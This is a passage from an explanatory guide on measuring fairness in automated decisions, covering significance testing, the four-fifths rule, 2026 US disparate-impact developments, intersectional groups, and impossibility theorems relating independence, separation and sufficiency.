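z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. By convention a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5% of the time when the underlying rates are equal.

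Under rule 1, p is 0.47 and z is about 2.5, so the gap is significant. If the bank had received only 50 applications from each group and approved 28 and 19, the rates would still be 56% and 38%, the difference 0.18 and the ratio 0.68. But z would be about 1.8, and the gap would not be significant.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap in the smaller sample runs from about −1 to 37 percentage points. The data therefore fit a very large disparity as well as none, so the second result is not evidence of parity. In a large enough sample, even a very small gap can be statistically significant. If a bank had 100,000 applicants in each group and approved 56% of one and 55.5% of the other, z would be about 2.3. That gap is probably real, but so small that few people would call it unfair.

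A significance test also doesn't show what caused a gap or whether the auditor compared the right property. Someone who thinks fairness requires equal error rates, which rule 1 has, can accept the test result and still consider the bank fair. If the 200 applicants are the only people of interest, chance hardly matters, because the bank did approve 18 more people in A than in B. The test is useful for judging what the same rule would do to other applicants like these.

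*Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, warns that the more subgroups an auditor checks, the more likely one is to fail by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Statistical corrections reduce false alarms but make it harder to detect a real gap in a small group.

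An ordinary significance test therefore favours the institution when data are scarce. The method in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the tolerance harder to meet when a group is small. It uses prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. To check independence, it compares how often each group's lists include a favourable label such as "approve". Before finding the lowest rate, it subtracts 1/(n + 1) from every group's rate, where n is the number of cases from that group. The subtraction is 1 percentage point for a group with 99 cases and 10 percentage points for a group with 9.

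Vadlamani and colleagues also point out that a regulator, rather than the people who build a model, may set the tolerance. Their example is the four-fifths rule, the best-known tolerance.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the rule, a hiring procedure shows signs of adverse impact if any group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers.

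If the bank in the lending example were an employer, rule 1 would fail the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.68. To pass, it would have to select 45 people from B instead of 38. In differential fairness, the four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22.

Software developers and researchers have applied the 80% threshold far beyond hiring, which Fairlearn strongly objects to. Even in US employment law, failing the rule only supports an initial case of discrimination. Someone still has to show a causal link, and a court will consider the details of the case. An employer who passes can still lose. Fairlearn argues that the threshold has no validity outside that setting, and that using it may give developers an unjustified sense of legal safety.

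The objection is even stronger when the base property changes. Suppose a screening program finds 95% of tumours in one group of patients and 77% in another. The ratio is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the program misses 5% of tumours in the first group and 23% in the second, more than four times the rate. Four fifths was a working threshold for hiring rates, and there's no reason to expect it to suit missed cancers. Vadlamani and colleagues extend the rule to prediction sets. This seems doubtful for a similar reason, since having "approve" on a list of possible labels is not the same as getting a loan.

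### Disparate-impact law in late 2026

The rule was originally used in disparate impact law, under which a practice that looks neutral can be illegal because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act.

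A gap in selection rates does not settle such a case. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the procedure by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The law thus uses a parity measure to decide which procedures need a justification, whereas a parity criterion in machine learning usually has no second stage in which a disparity can be justified.

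In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII. According to the law firm Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026), the department believes the guidelines allow liability for unequal outcomes without enough regard to intent, and so may push employers to take race into account to avoid trouble.

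That pressure can exist wherever there is a numerical tolerance. An employer just below the threshold can pass by selecting a few more people from the group that is behind, without improving its test. But the statute also lets the employer defend the test by showing that it measures something the job requires, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. The opinion emphasises that plaintiffs must show that a practice is unreasonable, according to a separate summary in the National Law Review, and it also rejects the EEOC's guidelines on validation studies, which employers use to show that a test is job-related.

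Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations on disparate impact (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July and will now treat school policies that fall harder on one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate impact cases because, it says, they exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

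The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

Title VII is still in force. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the June opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and the National Law Review expects employers to face growing state and local demands, including bias audits of automated hiring tools. It is unclear whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' validation methods once the Guidelines are gone.

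Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that AI makes the doctrine more important. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), she worries that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain. Intent would be hard to prove in such a case. A gap in selection rates may be the first sign that something is wrong, and the employer would then have to show that the screen measures what the job requires.

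### More than two groups

Most fairness measures start from one attribute with two values. Bian and You list twenty measures in a survey table, and only three allow for several attributes at once. They note that many of the rest can handle an attribute with more than two values but need additional design work to handle several attributes.

Merging groups to fit a two-group measure can hide a disparity. Suppose B in the lending example consists of two communities of 50 people each, and the bank approves 28 applicants from one and 10 from the other. The total is still 38, so the gap between A and B remains 18 points. But the first community's approval rate is 56%, the same as A's, while the second's is 20%, which is 36 points below A's and twice the merged gap.

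Checking each attribute separately can also miss a disparity. Suppose a bank approves 75% of the men in A and the women in B, but only 25% of the women in A and the men in B. If the four subgroups are the same size, men and women both have an approval rate of 50%, and so do A and B, so the disparity appears only when the auditor compares the intersections. FairBench can form every non-empty intersection and then make the same comparisons as before.

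The number of intersections grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and disability status give 80 subgroups and 3,160 pairs. If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly among them, each subgroup would have 12 or 13 people. Chance produces large gaps in groups that small. If a bank tossed a fair coin to decide each application from two groups of ten, it would fail the four-fifths rule about 56% of the time. A measure that takes the worst of 3,160 pairs will almost certainly pick up a large gap due to chance.

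New York City's audit requirement for automated hiring tools lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, suggests adding qualitative evidence when a group is too small for reliable statistics. A category's share of the population can also vary by place. American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3% of the US population but about 22% of Alaska's, so national figures can be a poor guide to what a local employer should expect.

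### Are the groups interchangeable?

Wang's main argument is that racism, sexism, ageism and discrimination against disabled people work differently, and that anyone who applies a method developed for one to another should justify doing so. Research papers often introduce the protected attribute as a variable A, "race or gender", and then use the same method for either. A symmetric measure builds in this uniform treatment, because swapping the labels of two groups leaves the result unchanged.

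Wang gives the example of a benchmark that tests language models for stereotypes by applying sentences such as "Women should not be in the STEM fields" to every group on its list, including Asians. But there is no such stereotype about Asians, and if anything the stereotype is the opposite. This method makes the benchmark larger, but some of its items no longer measure what they are supposed to. Wang also sees harm in profiling Asian people as good at maths but not in profiling women that way, so an equal rate of such remarks would not mean equal harm.

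Who belongs in the comparison can also depend on the attribute. Sorting Americans into Black and white leaves out about 11% of the population, while sorting them into men and women leaves out 1–2%. Counting a multiracial person in two racial groups may be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. The main US statute on age discrimination in employment protects people over 40, yet one popular evaluation of language models compares people over 60 with everyone younger. An auditor who used that evaluation to check a hiring tool could miss discrimination against applicants in their forties and fifties.

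US law also treats some attributes differently from others. When a government body classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the classification to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They apply a less demanding standard to classifications by sex. A public agency might therefore have more room to use group-specific thresholds to correct a gap between women and men than to correct an equally large gap between racial groups.

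Wang thinks that attention to context also helps with the growing number of intersections. When Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality in 1989, four groups were enough: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. An auditor can use the law and the history of discrimination in a given field to decide which combinations matter. This is sensible when the history is well known, but it could miss an unexpected disparity, such as one that a new system produces through an odd combination of features. A broad search is more likely to find such a disparity, but it also raises more false alarms.

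Wang's example of a chatbot that teaches algebra shows that equal treatment can be the wrong aim. The developers might want it to treat girls and boys alike, but research suggests that students from different cultures can learn better from word problems with familiar content and language. A chatbot that adapted its problems this way would fail a test that required identical output for every group.

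There is still a good case for uniform measures, and Wang makes part of it. Whether anyone measures a disparity often depends on how easy it is to measure. If a company already has a tool for comparing pay between women and men, adding a label for disability takes little work and may draw attention to a group the company had ignored. A pay gap means much the same thing in both cases. One clear disparity, even on a crude measure, is enough to show that a supposedly objective model discriminates.

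A uniform measure also leaves an institution less freedom to pick the comparison that makes it look best. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos recommend monitoring many kinds of bias together and having people judge the worrying results in context. In their sample report, people would find out which group had the 4.9% selection rate, and why, before deciding whether the gap was unfair.

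## Why groups cannot be made alike in every property at once

Even after a bank has chosen its tolerance, list of groups and formula, it may still be unable to make the groups alike in every property. When base rates differ between groups, making them equal in one property generally makes them unequal in another. This conflict follows from a simple identity.

Everyone the bank approves either would repay or would not. Write b for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. Then

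selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Under rule 1 of the lending example, this gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for group A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for group B. Rule 1 has the same error rates in both groups, so subtracting one line from the other leaves

selection gap = (b_A − b_B) × (TPR − FPR)

or 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The first factor is the difference in how often the groups repay, and the second measures how well the rule tells repayers from non-repayers. If the bank keeps its error rates equal, it can close the selection gap only when one of these factors is zero.

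Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) derive the same result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and illustrate it with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Among the applicants, a third of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The table shows three possible policies, with the rate for experienced workers first.

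| | No better than chance | Equal error rates | Equal selection and true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% | 30%, 30% |
| True positive rate | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% |
| False positive rate | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 10%, 26% |

Only the policy in the first column equalizes all three rates, and it does no better than a lottery that picks 30% of applicants. Bargh and colleagues point out that institutions often check only selection rates, because this doesn't require knowing what people later did. They urge institutions that do this to check first whether base rates differ between groups. If base rates do differ, a policy with equal selection rates has unequal error rates unless it selects no better than a lottery.

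### Why any two of the three criteria conflict

The same reasoning applies to scores as well as decisions. If a score satisfies both independence and separation, the identity holds at every threshold. Independence makes the selection gap zero at each threshold, so when base rates are unequal, the true positive rate must equal the false positive rate at each one. The score then has the same distribution among repayers and non-repayers, so it does not help the bank predict who will repay. An example is a score of 0.45 for everyone.

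To see why independence conflicts with sufficiency, divide each group by the bank's decision. The base rate is an average of the repayment rates among approved and refused applicants:

b = selection rate × repayment rate of the approved + refusal rate × repayment rate of the refused

In group A under rule 1, the base rate is 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60. Independence makes the selection and refusal rates equal across groups, and sufficiency makes the two repayment rates equal. All four rates in the calculation then match across groups, so the base rates must match too. If the base rates differ, no rule can satisfy both criteria, whatever its accuracy. The same argument applies to scores, with an average over all the scores instead of the two decisions.

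The remaining pair, separation and sufficiency, allows one exception. Start with a calibrated score. Its average in each group must equal the group's base rate, because a share s of the people with score s repay. Now let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of non-repayers. Separation makes x and y the same in both groups, so in the lending example

- group A: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6
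- group B: 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3(y − x) = 0.3, so y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y = 1 and x = 0. Every repayer therefore has a score of 1 and every non-repayer a score of 0, so the score predicts perfectly. The same proof works for a score that satisfies sufficiency without being calibrated if we first replace each score with the actual repayment rate of the people who have it.

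This is essentially the proof that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan gave in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They drew the two equations as lines, which cross only at x = 0 and y = 1 when base rates differ and coincide when base rates are equal. Their theorem is slightly stronger than the conflict between separation and sufficiency, because it requires only the average scores of repayers and of non-repayers to match between groups, not the whole distributions. It also applies to scores given by a judge or a loan officer, because the proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced.

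Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions. The rates within any group satisfy

FPR = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be in the same ratio as their odds of repaying, b/(1 − b). In the lending example the odds are 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B, so A's false positive rate must be 3.5 times B's. If the bank approved 24 of B's 30 repayers and wanted the same precision as in A, it could approve only 4 of B's 70 non-repayers, a false positive rate of 5.7% compared with 20% in A.

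The formula also shows how much of the COMPAS disparity followed from the groups' different reoffending rates. On ProPublica's published counts, equal precision and equal true positive rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because the program also labelled a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders as higher risk. When reoffending rates differ, equal precision forces a gap in at least one error rate, but not the particular gaps that COMPAS produced.

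Chouldechova's result has an exception that the full sufficiency criterion lacks, because precision is only half of sufficiency. A very cautious bank might approve half of the repayers in each group and no one else. Precision would be 100% in both groups, and the error rates would match too. But 43% of the refused applicants in A would have repaid, compared with 18% in B, so the rule would violate sufficiency.

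Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan set out all three pairwise conflicts in their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Matsui Smola and Smola showed that a perfect score is the only exception to the last conflict. These results are not arguments against requiring a single criterion, because a bank can satisfy independence, separation or sufficiency alone. If base rates are equal, it can satisfy all three.

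### The theorem on finite lists

These proofs concern particular pairs of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that the problem affects any finite list of criteria, even with equal base rates. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the game's slogan about catching them all.

In this set-up, a criterion requires some function of a person's data to have the same average in both groups. If the function is 1 for people the bank approves and 0 for everyone else, the criterion is equal selection rates. If the function is income, the criterion is equal average income.

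The idea of the proof is geometric. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, constructed so that different distributions always correspond to different points. The difference between the groups is an arrow, δ, from one point to the other. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and the gap it detects depends on how far δ extends in that direction. A set of criteria can therefore miss a difference in another direction, just as comparing the positions of two lamps only from east to west and from north to south shows no difference if one hangs directly above the other.

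The proof takes four steps.

1. Suppose the two groups pass every criterion on a list of m. The arrow δ is then at right angles to all m directions.
2. The groups' data differ, so δ has some length greater than zero.
3. Take the direction of δ itself as a new criterion. It is at right angles to everything on the list, so the list did not already contain it, even in combination.
4. The gap in this direction is the full length of δ, so the groups fail the new criterion.

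For any one pair of groups, a single well-chosen criterion is enough to reveal the difference, but no finite list chosen in advance works for every pair. Suppose the list contains only average income, and A has a quarter of its members at each of four incomes: 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 dollars. If B has 35%, 5%, 35% and 25% at those incomes, the average is 50,000 dollars in both groups, although far fewer people in B earn 40,000. A longer list can fail in the same way if the data can take enough different values. A list of m criteria sets m equations, and the requirement that the shares add up to one sets another. With m + 2 shares to adjust, there are more unknowns than equations, so the shares can change while still meeting every criterion.

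A longer list does reduce the difference that can remain. The most useful criteria, in the worst case, are those that check the directions in which the combined data vary most. If λ_j is the variance in the j-th of these directions, the largest difference that the best m criteria can miss is

R × λ_(m+1)^r

where R and r describe how much of the difference between the groups can lie in directions with little variation. If the variances shrink in proportion to j^(−α), the worst remaining difference shrinks in proportion to m^(−αr). The theorem always allows r = 1/2 and R = 2, so with α = 2, for example, doubling the number of criteria roughly halves the worst case. It never reaches zero as long as there is variation left to check.

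On real data the difference can shrink quickly. Matsui Smola and Smola measured how much of the squared length of δ remained in three datasets. With the best general-purpose criteria, it fell to 10% after 2 criteria on the COMPAS data, 12 on Adult (a standard set of US income records) and 30 on income data from California. But 10% of the squared length is still about 32% of the length. When they used the averages of ordinary input features instead, the results depended heavily on the order of the features. On Adult, reaching 10% took 34 features in column order but only 4 when the feature with the largest gap came first.

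### Is every remaining difference unfair?

Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that no finite checklist can certify that an algorithm is fair. This conclusion depends on the premise that any difference between the groups' data counts as unfairness, which the geometry cannot establish.

Suppose a bank lends to everyone who applies, on the same terms. If the two groups have different incomes, the theorem still yields a criterion that the groups fail, but that criterion concerns the applicants' incomes, not how the bank treats them. One may object to the income gap, but it would be odd to call the lending policy unfair because of it. The criterion might even concern a trait such as height, which few people would think a lender had to equalize.

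Someone who holds that only certain properties matter can therefore accept the proof and reject the conclusion. If fairness in lending means equal true positive rates, then checking that one property is enough to certify it. A short list of properties is also enough when the relevant data take only a few values. For example, when the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no, the base rate and the two error rates determine every other rate in the lending tables, so groups that match on those three match on all the others.

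Matsui Smola and Smola concede much of this. They note that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria, and that whether a remaining difference matters for a decision depends on the application. They also recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people affected. These concessions undercut their explanation of why the fairness debate has lasted sixty years. Neither side in the disputes over tests and COMPAS had checked a long list of agreed criteria and then found another violation.

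The theorem is more troubling for an auditor who does not yet know which properties matter. If a system passes ten tests, the auditor can't infer that it will pass an eleventh, and a company that advertises the ten results hasn't shown that its system treats groups alike in general.

Even infinitely many criteria may not make two groups alike in every property. Calibration already contains infinitely many, one for each way of weighting the scores, but they all depend only on the score and the outcome, so two groups could satisfy every one and still differ in the rest of their data. A complete set of tests can establish a narrower kind of equality. For example, if selection rates are equal at every threshold, the score satisfies independence. But when base rates differ, also requiring separation or sufficiency leads to the same pairwise conflicts as before.

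### Features that hide the group

If differences in the data cause the problem, one can try to change the data, as researchers do in fair representation learning. They train a program to turn each application into new features that help predict the outcome but no longer reveal the applicant's group. Any model built on those features would then be fair without further checks.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this is impossible in its strict form. For every possible model to satisfy both independence and separation, the features themselves must have the same distribution across groups, both overall and within each outcome. Consider any event involving the features, such as a value above 5. By the identity at the start of this section, its probability differs between the groups by

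(b_A − b_B) × (its probability among repayers − its probability among non-repayers)

Independence makes the difference between the groups' base rates, multiplied by the difference in an event's probability between repayers and non-repayers, equal zero. If the base rates differ, the event must be equally likely among repayers and non-repayers. Since this holds for every event defined by the features, the features carry no information about repayment.

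Both conditions are needed, because features that hide the group overall can still be informative if they reveal it among people with the same outcome. Under rule 2, for example, the decisions help to predict repayment and hide the group overall, but anyone who repays and was refused must belong to A.

Features that hide the group only partly can keep some of their predictive value. For a yes-or-no decision, Matsui Smola and Smola's limit on the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group is

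|TPR − FPR| ≤ (selection gap + larger error-rate gap) / base-rate gap

Rule 1 reaches this limit exactly, since (0.18 + 0) / 0.3 = 0.6. The bank could shrink the gap in selection rates and stay at the limit by refusing a random half of all applicants before applying the rule. Selection rates would fall to 28% and 19%, halving the gap to 0.09, and the difference between the true and false positive rates would halve to 0.3. But the ratio of the two selection rates would not change, and the bank would turn away more good borrowers from both groups.

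Requiring a small selection gap as well as equal error rates can force the bank to make many more wrong decisions. Rule 1 makes the wrong decision for 20% of applicants. If the selection gap is capped at 5 points and error rates are still equal, a further bound in the same paper implies that the bank would be wrong about at least 37.5% of applicants, compared with 45% if it refused everyone.

In tests on the same three datasets, most of the fair-feature methods fell well short of the limit. A simpler method, which draws each applicant's threshold at random from a distribution specific to their group, reached the limit as long as error rates stayed equal. With exactly equal error rates, predictive value fell only for the group that was easier to predict, because the method used less of the available information about that group. The method must use group membership to make decisions, which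 the law may forbid.

### How close is close enough?

Even approximate versions of conflicting criteria can be satisfied together only in limited cases, which matters because exact equality is rarely the aim in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if their three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) contains a similar theorem for other combinations of error rates, in which the impossibility weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen.

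Bell (2023), however, concludes in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models have nearly equal false negative rates, false positive rates and precision across groups, even when base rates differ moderately.

The two results are compatible because even an inaccurate score can nearly meet the criteria when the base-rate gap is small. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, for a calibrated score, the base-rate gap times the average prediction error cannot exceed the tolerance for differences between the groups' average scores within each outcome. With a base-rate gap of 30 points and a tolerance of 5, the average error can be at most 0.17, which requires a very accurate score. With a gap of 10 points, the limit is 0.5, which a score that gave everyone their group's base rate would meet.

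The next table shows the effect on decisions. Each row assumes that error rates are exactly equal across the two groups.

| Base rates | True and false positive rates | Precision | Precision gap (points) | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 80% and 20% | 86% and 63% | 23 | 18 |
| 60% and 30% | 95% and 5% | 97% and 89% | 8 | 27 |
| 50% and 40% | 80% and 20% | 80% and 73% | 7 | 6 |
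| 50% and 40% | 95% and 5% | 95% and 93% | 2 | 9 |

Better prediction narrows the gap in precision between groups but widens the gap in their selection rates. An institution that wants groups to have similar error rates and precision can therefore make substantial progress by improving its data. If it also wants equal selection rates, the same improvement makes that goal harder to reach.

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

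Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply the two criteria to different things. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require the score to be calibrated but require equal error rates only of the decisions based on it. They prove that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with the same cutoff for every group if, in each group, approved applicants repay at a rate at or above the cutoff and refused applicants repay at a rate below it.

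Rule 1 meets this condition with a cutoff of 0.5. If approved applicants in A receive a score of 0.86 and refused ones 0.27, and the corresponding scores in B are 0.63 and 0.10, then each score matches the repayment rate of the people who receive it. A bank that lends to everyone above 0.5 will make the same decisions as rule 1, with equal error rates.

This is consistent with the theorems because the score does not satisfy separation and the decisions do not satisfy sufficiency. The score may have to be less informative than the data allow, because a bank that knew more about each applicant would often want to decide differently. Reich and Vijaykumar found that their method could remove the error-rate gaps in COMPAS classifications while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending example, the lender made more profit and creditworthy people got more loans than when sensitive features were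 simply left out. The method works more easily when the data predict outcomes well, which is a reason to be careful about deleting features to make decisions fairer.

### More than two outcomes

Independence and separation do not always conflict when there are three or more outcomes. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, prove that an informative classifier can satisfy both if the groups differ only in ways that leave its predictions unchanged.

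Suppose borrowers may pay on time, pay late or default. In group A, 40% pay on time and 20% pay late, while in group B the shares are 20% and 40%. The default rate is 40% in both. A classifier that distinguishes defaulters from payers, but treats punctual and late payers alike, can have the same error rates in both groups and still make each prediction at the same rate in both. This is possible because the groups' base rates differ only for on-time and late payment, which the classifier does not distinguish.

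The formal condition uses a matrix M, whose entries give the probability of each prediction for each actual outcome. For every group, multiplying M by the differences between the group's outcome rates and the population's must give zero. The rank of M, which is its number of linearly independent columns, must also be at least 2 and less than the number of outcomes. If the rank were 1, the predictions would not depend on the actual outcomes. If M had full rank, any difference in outcome rates between groups would affect the predictions.

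Grazioso and colleagues expect this to happen very rarely by chance, because the differences between groups come from the population, while M depends on the model and on random choices made during training. A designer could make it happen by ignoring the distinction on which the groups differ, but that distinction may be important. Merging outcomes for an audit can also hide a gap. In one of their tests on the Adult data, with three classes based on income and education, the gap between men and women was 0.05 when they compared one class with the other two combined, but the largest gap across all three classes was 0.32.

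Allowing more outcomes does not generally make separation and sufficiency compatible. Grazioso and colleagues prove that the two still conflict when a group with unusual outcome rates receives some prediction that has a positive probability under every actual outcome. Most imperfect classifiers make at least one such prediction.

### When people respond to the rule

The impossibility proofs take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026) drop that assumption in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* for cases such as tax compliance, where people decide how to behave knowing that an institution will classify them.

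In their model, each person can comply at some personal cost, which may be negative for those who would comply anyway. A favourable classification brings a benefit r, the stakes. Complying raises the chance of that classification from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if

cost ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The share of a group that complies is its base rate, which the institution can now change. It first equalizes the error rates across groups by adding randomness to its decisions, then adjusts r for each group until compliance is equal. With equal base rates and error rates, every other rate in the lending tables would also match, so the institution satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency together. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, because equal base rates are one of their exceptions.

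Making groups comply at equal rates may require the same decision to have different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty give an example in which the costs of complying follow a normal curve with an average of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without incentives, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. The institution can raise Y's compliance to 50% by rewarding a favourable classification in Y but not in X. Attaching the same consequences to decisions in both groups could never close this gap, because a larger share of X complies at every level of incentive.

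Equal stakes can succeed when the cost distributions cross. If X's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, a strong enough common reward brings both groups to 84% compliance. But if Y's average cost is −1 instead of 1, 50% of X and 84% of Y would comply before the policy, and the institution can make the groups match only by penalizing compliance until both rates fall to 16%.

Penn and Patty offer their construction as a proof of what is possible, not as a recommendation. To use it, an institution would need to know much about each group's costs, and courts might well object to fines or benefits that depended on race or sex. The construction also can't help when the relevant behaviour is in the past or isn't a choice, as with a criminal record or a medical diagnosis.

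## Choosing the property from assumptions about what the data measure

The impossibility theorems apply when base rates differ between groups, but recorded base rates may not match the true ones. Court files record rearrests, which are an imperfect measure of reoffending. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, the groups may differ much more in the files than in their behaviour. Beliefs about how records relate to reality therefore affect which property it makes sense to equalize.

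### Three spaces and two axioms

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision as passing through three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities on which the decision-maker would ideally base the decision, such as an applicant's ability. Nobody can observe these qualities directly, so the observed space contains measurements that stand in for them, such as test scores. The decision space contains the results, such as "admit" or "reject".

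Each space has a distance between people. Two applicants are close in the construct space if they really are similar for the purpose at hand, and close in the observed space if their files look similar. The distortion of a map f from one space to another is the smallest number ρ such that, for every two people p and q,

|d(p, q) − d′(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ

where d is the distance in the first space and d′ the distance in the second. If two applicants differ by 0.10 in ability but by 0.25 in test score, the test has a distortion of at least 0.15.

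The first axiom is "what you see is what you get", or WYSIWYG. It holds if some map from the construct space to the observed space has distortion of at most ε, a small number such as 0.01. In college admissions, this means that some combination of grades and test scores correctly compares applicants' true abilities.

The second axiom is "we're all equal", or WAE. It holds if, for every two groups i and j,

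W(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) < ε

where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the groups as they appear in the construct space. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the members of one group, by the cheapest plan, to reproduce the distribution of the other. Under WAE, individuals can differ a great deal in ability, but every group has nearly the same mix of abilities.

WYSIWYG concerns the link between ability and measurement, while WAE concerns ability alone, so both axioms can be true or both false. If the groups are similar in ability and the test measures ability well, both are true and the groups' scores will be similar too. If the scores differ substantially, therefore, at least one axiom is false. Both are false if the test exaggerates a real difference in ability.

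WAE applies indistinguishability to people before anyone makes a decision about them. It assumes that nobody could tell the groups apart by the quality that should determine the decision. If this is true, any gap in the decisions must have come from the measurements or the decision rule, and requiring parity removes it.

### What each axiom can guarantee

Under WYSIWYG, Friedler and colleagues can guarantee a form of individual fairness, in which people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. The proof adds the errors from measurement and from the decision rule. Suppose two applicants differ by 0.02 in true ability. If measurement changes distances by at most 0.01, their files differ by at most 0.03. If the decision rule adds at most 0.01, their decisions differ by at most 0.04. This works for scores or probabilities of admission, but a yes-or-no rule still has the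 cut-off problem described earlier.

Under WAE, the guarantee is non-discrimination, which means that the decision process does not distort distances between groups much more than distances within them. The ratio of between-group to within-group distortion is the group skew, and the proof bounds it in three steps.

1. By the axiom, the groups start within ε of each other in the construct space.
2. A rule that enforces parity with tolerance ε′ leaves them within ε′ of each other in the decision space. The distance between any two groups has therefore changed by no more than the larger of ε and ε′.
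3. The distortion within groups is at least δ, a small amount of random noise that Friedler and colleagues add so that the ratio never divides by zero. The group skew is therefore at most max(ε, ε′)/δ.

The proof assumes nothing about the measurements, so the guarantee holds however biased the test is, but it depends entirely on step 1. Suppose one group really is better prepared and the test exaggerates its lead. Enforcing parity would give that group worse decisions than its preparation warrants, which is discrimination by the same definition. Treating similar scores alike would instead carry the exaggerated lead into the decisions and disadvantage the other group.

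### Disparity amplification

In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) use the two worldviews to choose between parity criteria. They apply the idea of a construct to the outcome being predicted. Y′ is the true outcome, such as whether a person commits another crime, and Y is the recorded one, such as whether police arrest that person again. In their simplified version, WAE means that Y′ is independent of group, and WYSIWYG means that Y′ = Y.

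A model shows disparity amplification if its predictions differ between the groups by more than the true outcomes do:

D(Ŷ in A ‖ Ŷ in B) > D(Y′ in A ‖ Y′ in B)

D is again total variation distance. For yes-or-no decisions, this means the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in true base rates. The idea is that a real difference between groups can justify a difference in decisions, but not a larger one.

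Yeom and Tschantz say that a worldview supports a criterion if every model that meets the criterion avoids amplification and a model that predicted the construct perfectly would meet the criterion. WAE supports independence, because equal selection rates leave no gap and a perfect model would select equally from equal groups. WYSIWYG supports separation. The earlier formula for the selection gap shows that this gap can't exceed the base-rate gap when error rates are equal, and a perfect model has equal error rates because it makes no errors.

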